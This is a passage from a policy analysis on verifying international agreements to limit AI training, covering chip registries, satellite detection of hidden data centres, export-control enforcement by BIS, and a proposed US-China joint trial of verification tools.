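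The bureau also has the least experience in finding out what chips are doing, which matters most for verifying an agreement to limit training. Export officers mainly want to know where chips are and who has them. Ansari found that the tools most needed to verify a treaty, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature. Ansari recommends equipment that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, because nobody can make it tamper-proof.

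### Hidden data centres

A country could cheat in a building it had never declared. In the late 1980s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to assess countries as a whole.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites should find the roughly 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run with 10^26 operations, but could miss the roughly 1,900 that could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in two months.

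Export enforcement can make this search easier. If officials tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to look for hidden chips only among those sold before tracking began. The computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and 84% is less than two years old. A registry started two years before an agreement could therefore cover 84% of the computing power that existed when governments signed it, but only if it included chips sold inside the United States.

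The remaining 16% would still be about 3.2 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, a hundred times as many as a 90-day run with 10^26 operations needs. Most would belong to known companies that could declare them. But Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the chips it counted to a particular company, and hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner.

### The case for building the tools anyway

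The reply to these objections is that any agreement will need working tools and trained people, whoever runs it. Chip makers have to put secure keys and timing software into chips before anyone can use the chips to check whether a promise is being kept. Belfield's treaty plan starts with a registry, records of each chip's movements and random audits, all of which would also help BIS catch smugglers now. Inspectors who have learned to spot a dummy server could use that skill anywhere. Avellar and Grunewald more modestly present export controls as a chance to test methods that a wider agreement might use.

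This argument is more persuasive about the equipment than about the bureau, since China is unlikely to welcome BIS agents as inspectors. Private auditors could more plausibly move to an international body, which is a good reason for advocates to support accrediting them. If an agreement is ten years away, few of the inspectors BIS trains in 2027 are likely to be available for it, because people forget skills or change jobs. A registry and the chip designs could last that long.

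Using these tools against China first might make China less willing to accept them later. But China would probably distrust any system that only Americans had designed and run, so waiting would not remove the problem. The designers could do more to reduce that distrust by publishing how the timing checks work, letting outsiders test them, and running them on American data centres that volunteer.

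The dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 would be a natural place to propose a small joint trial, with one data centre in each country and timing servers that both sides had examined. BIS might have to approve even that. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, so showing Chinese engineers how the checks inside an American chip work could require a licence.
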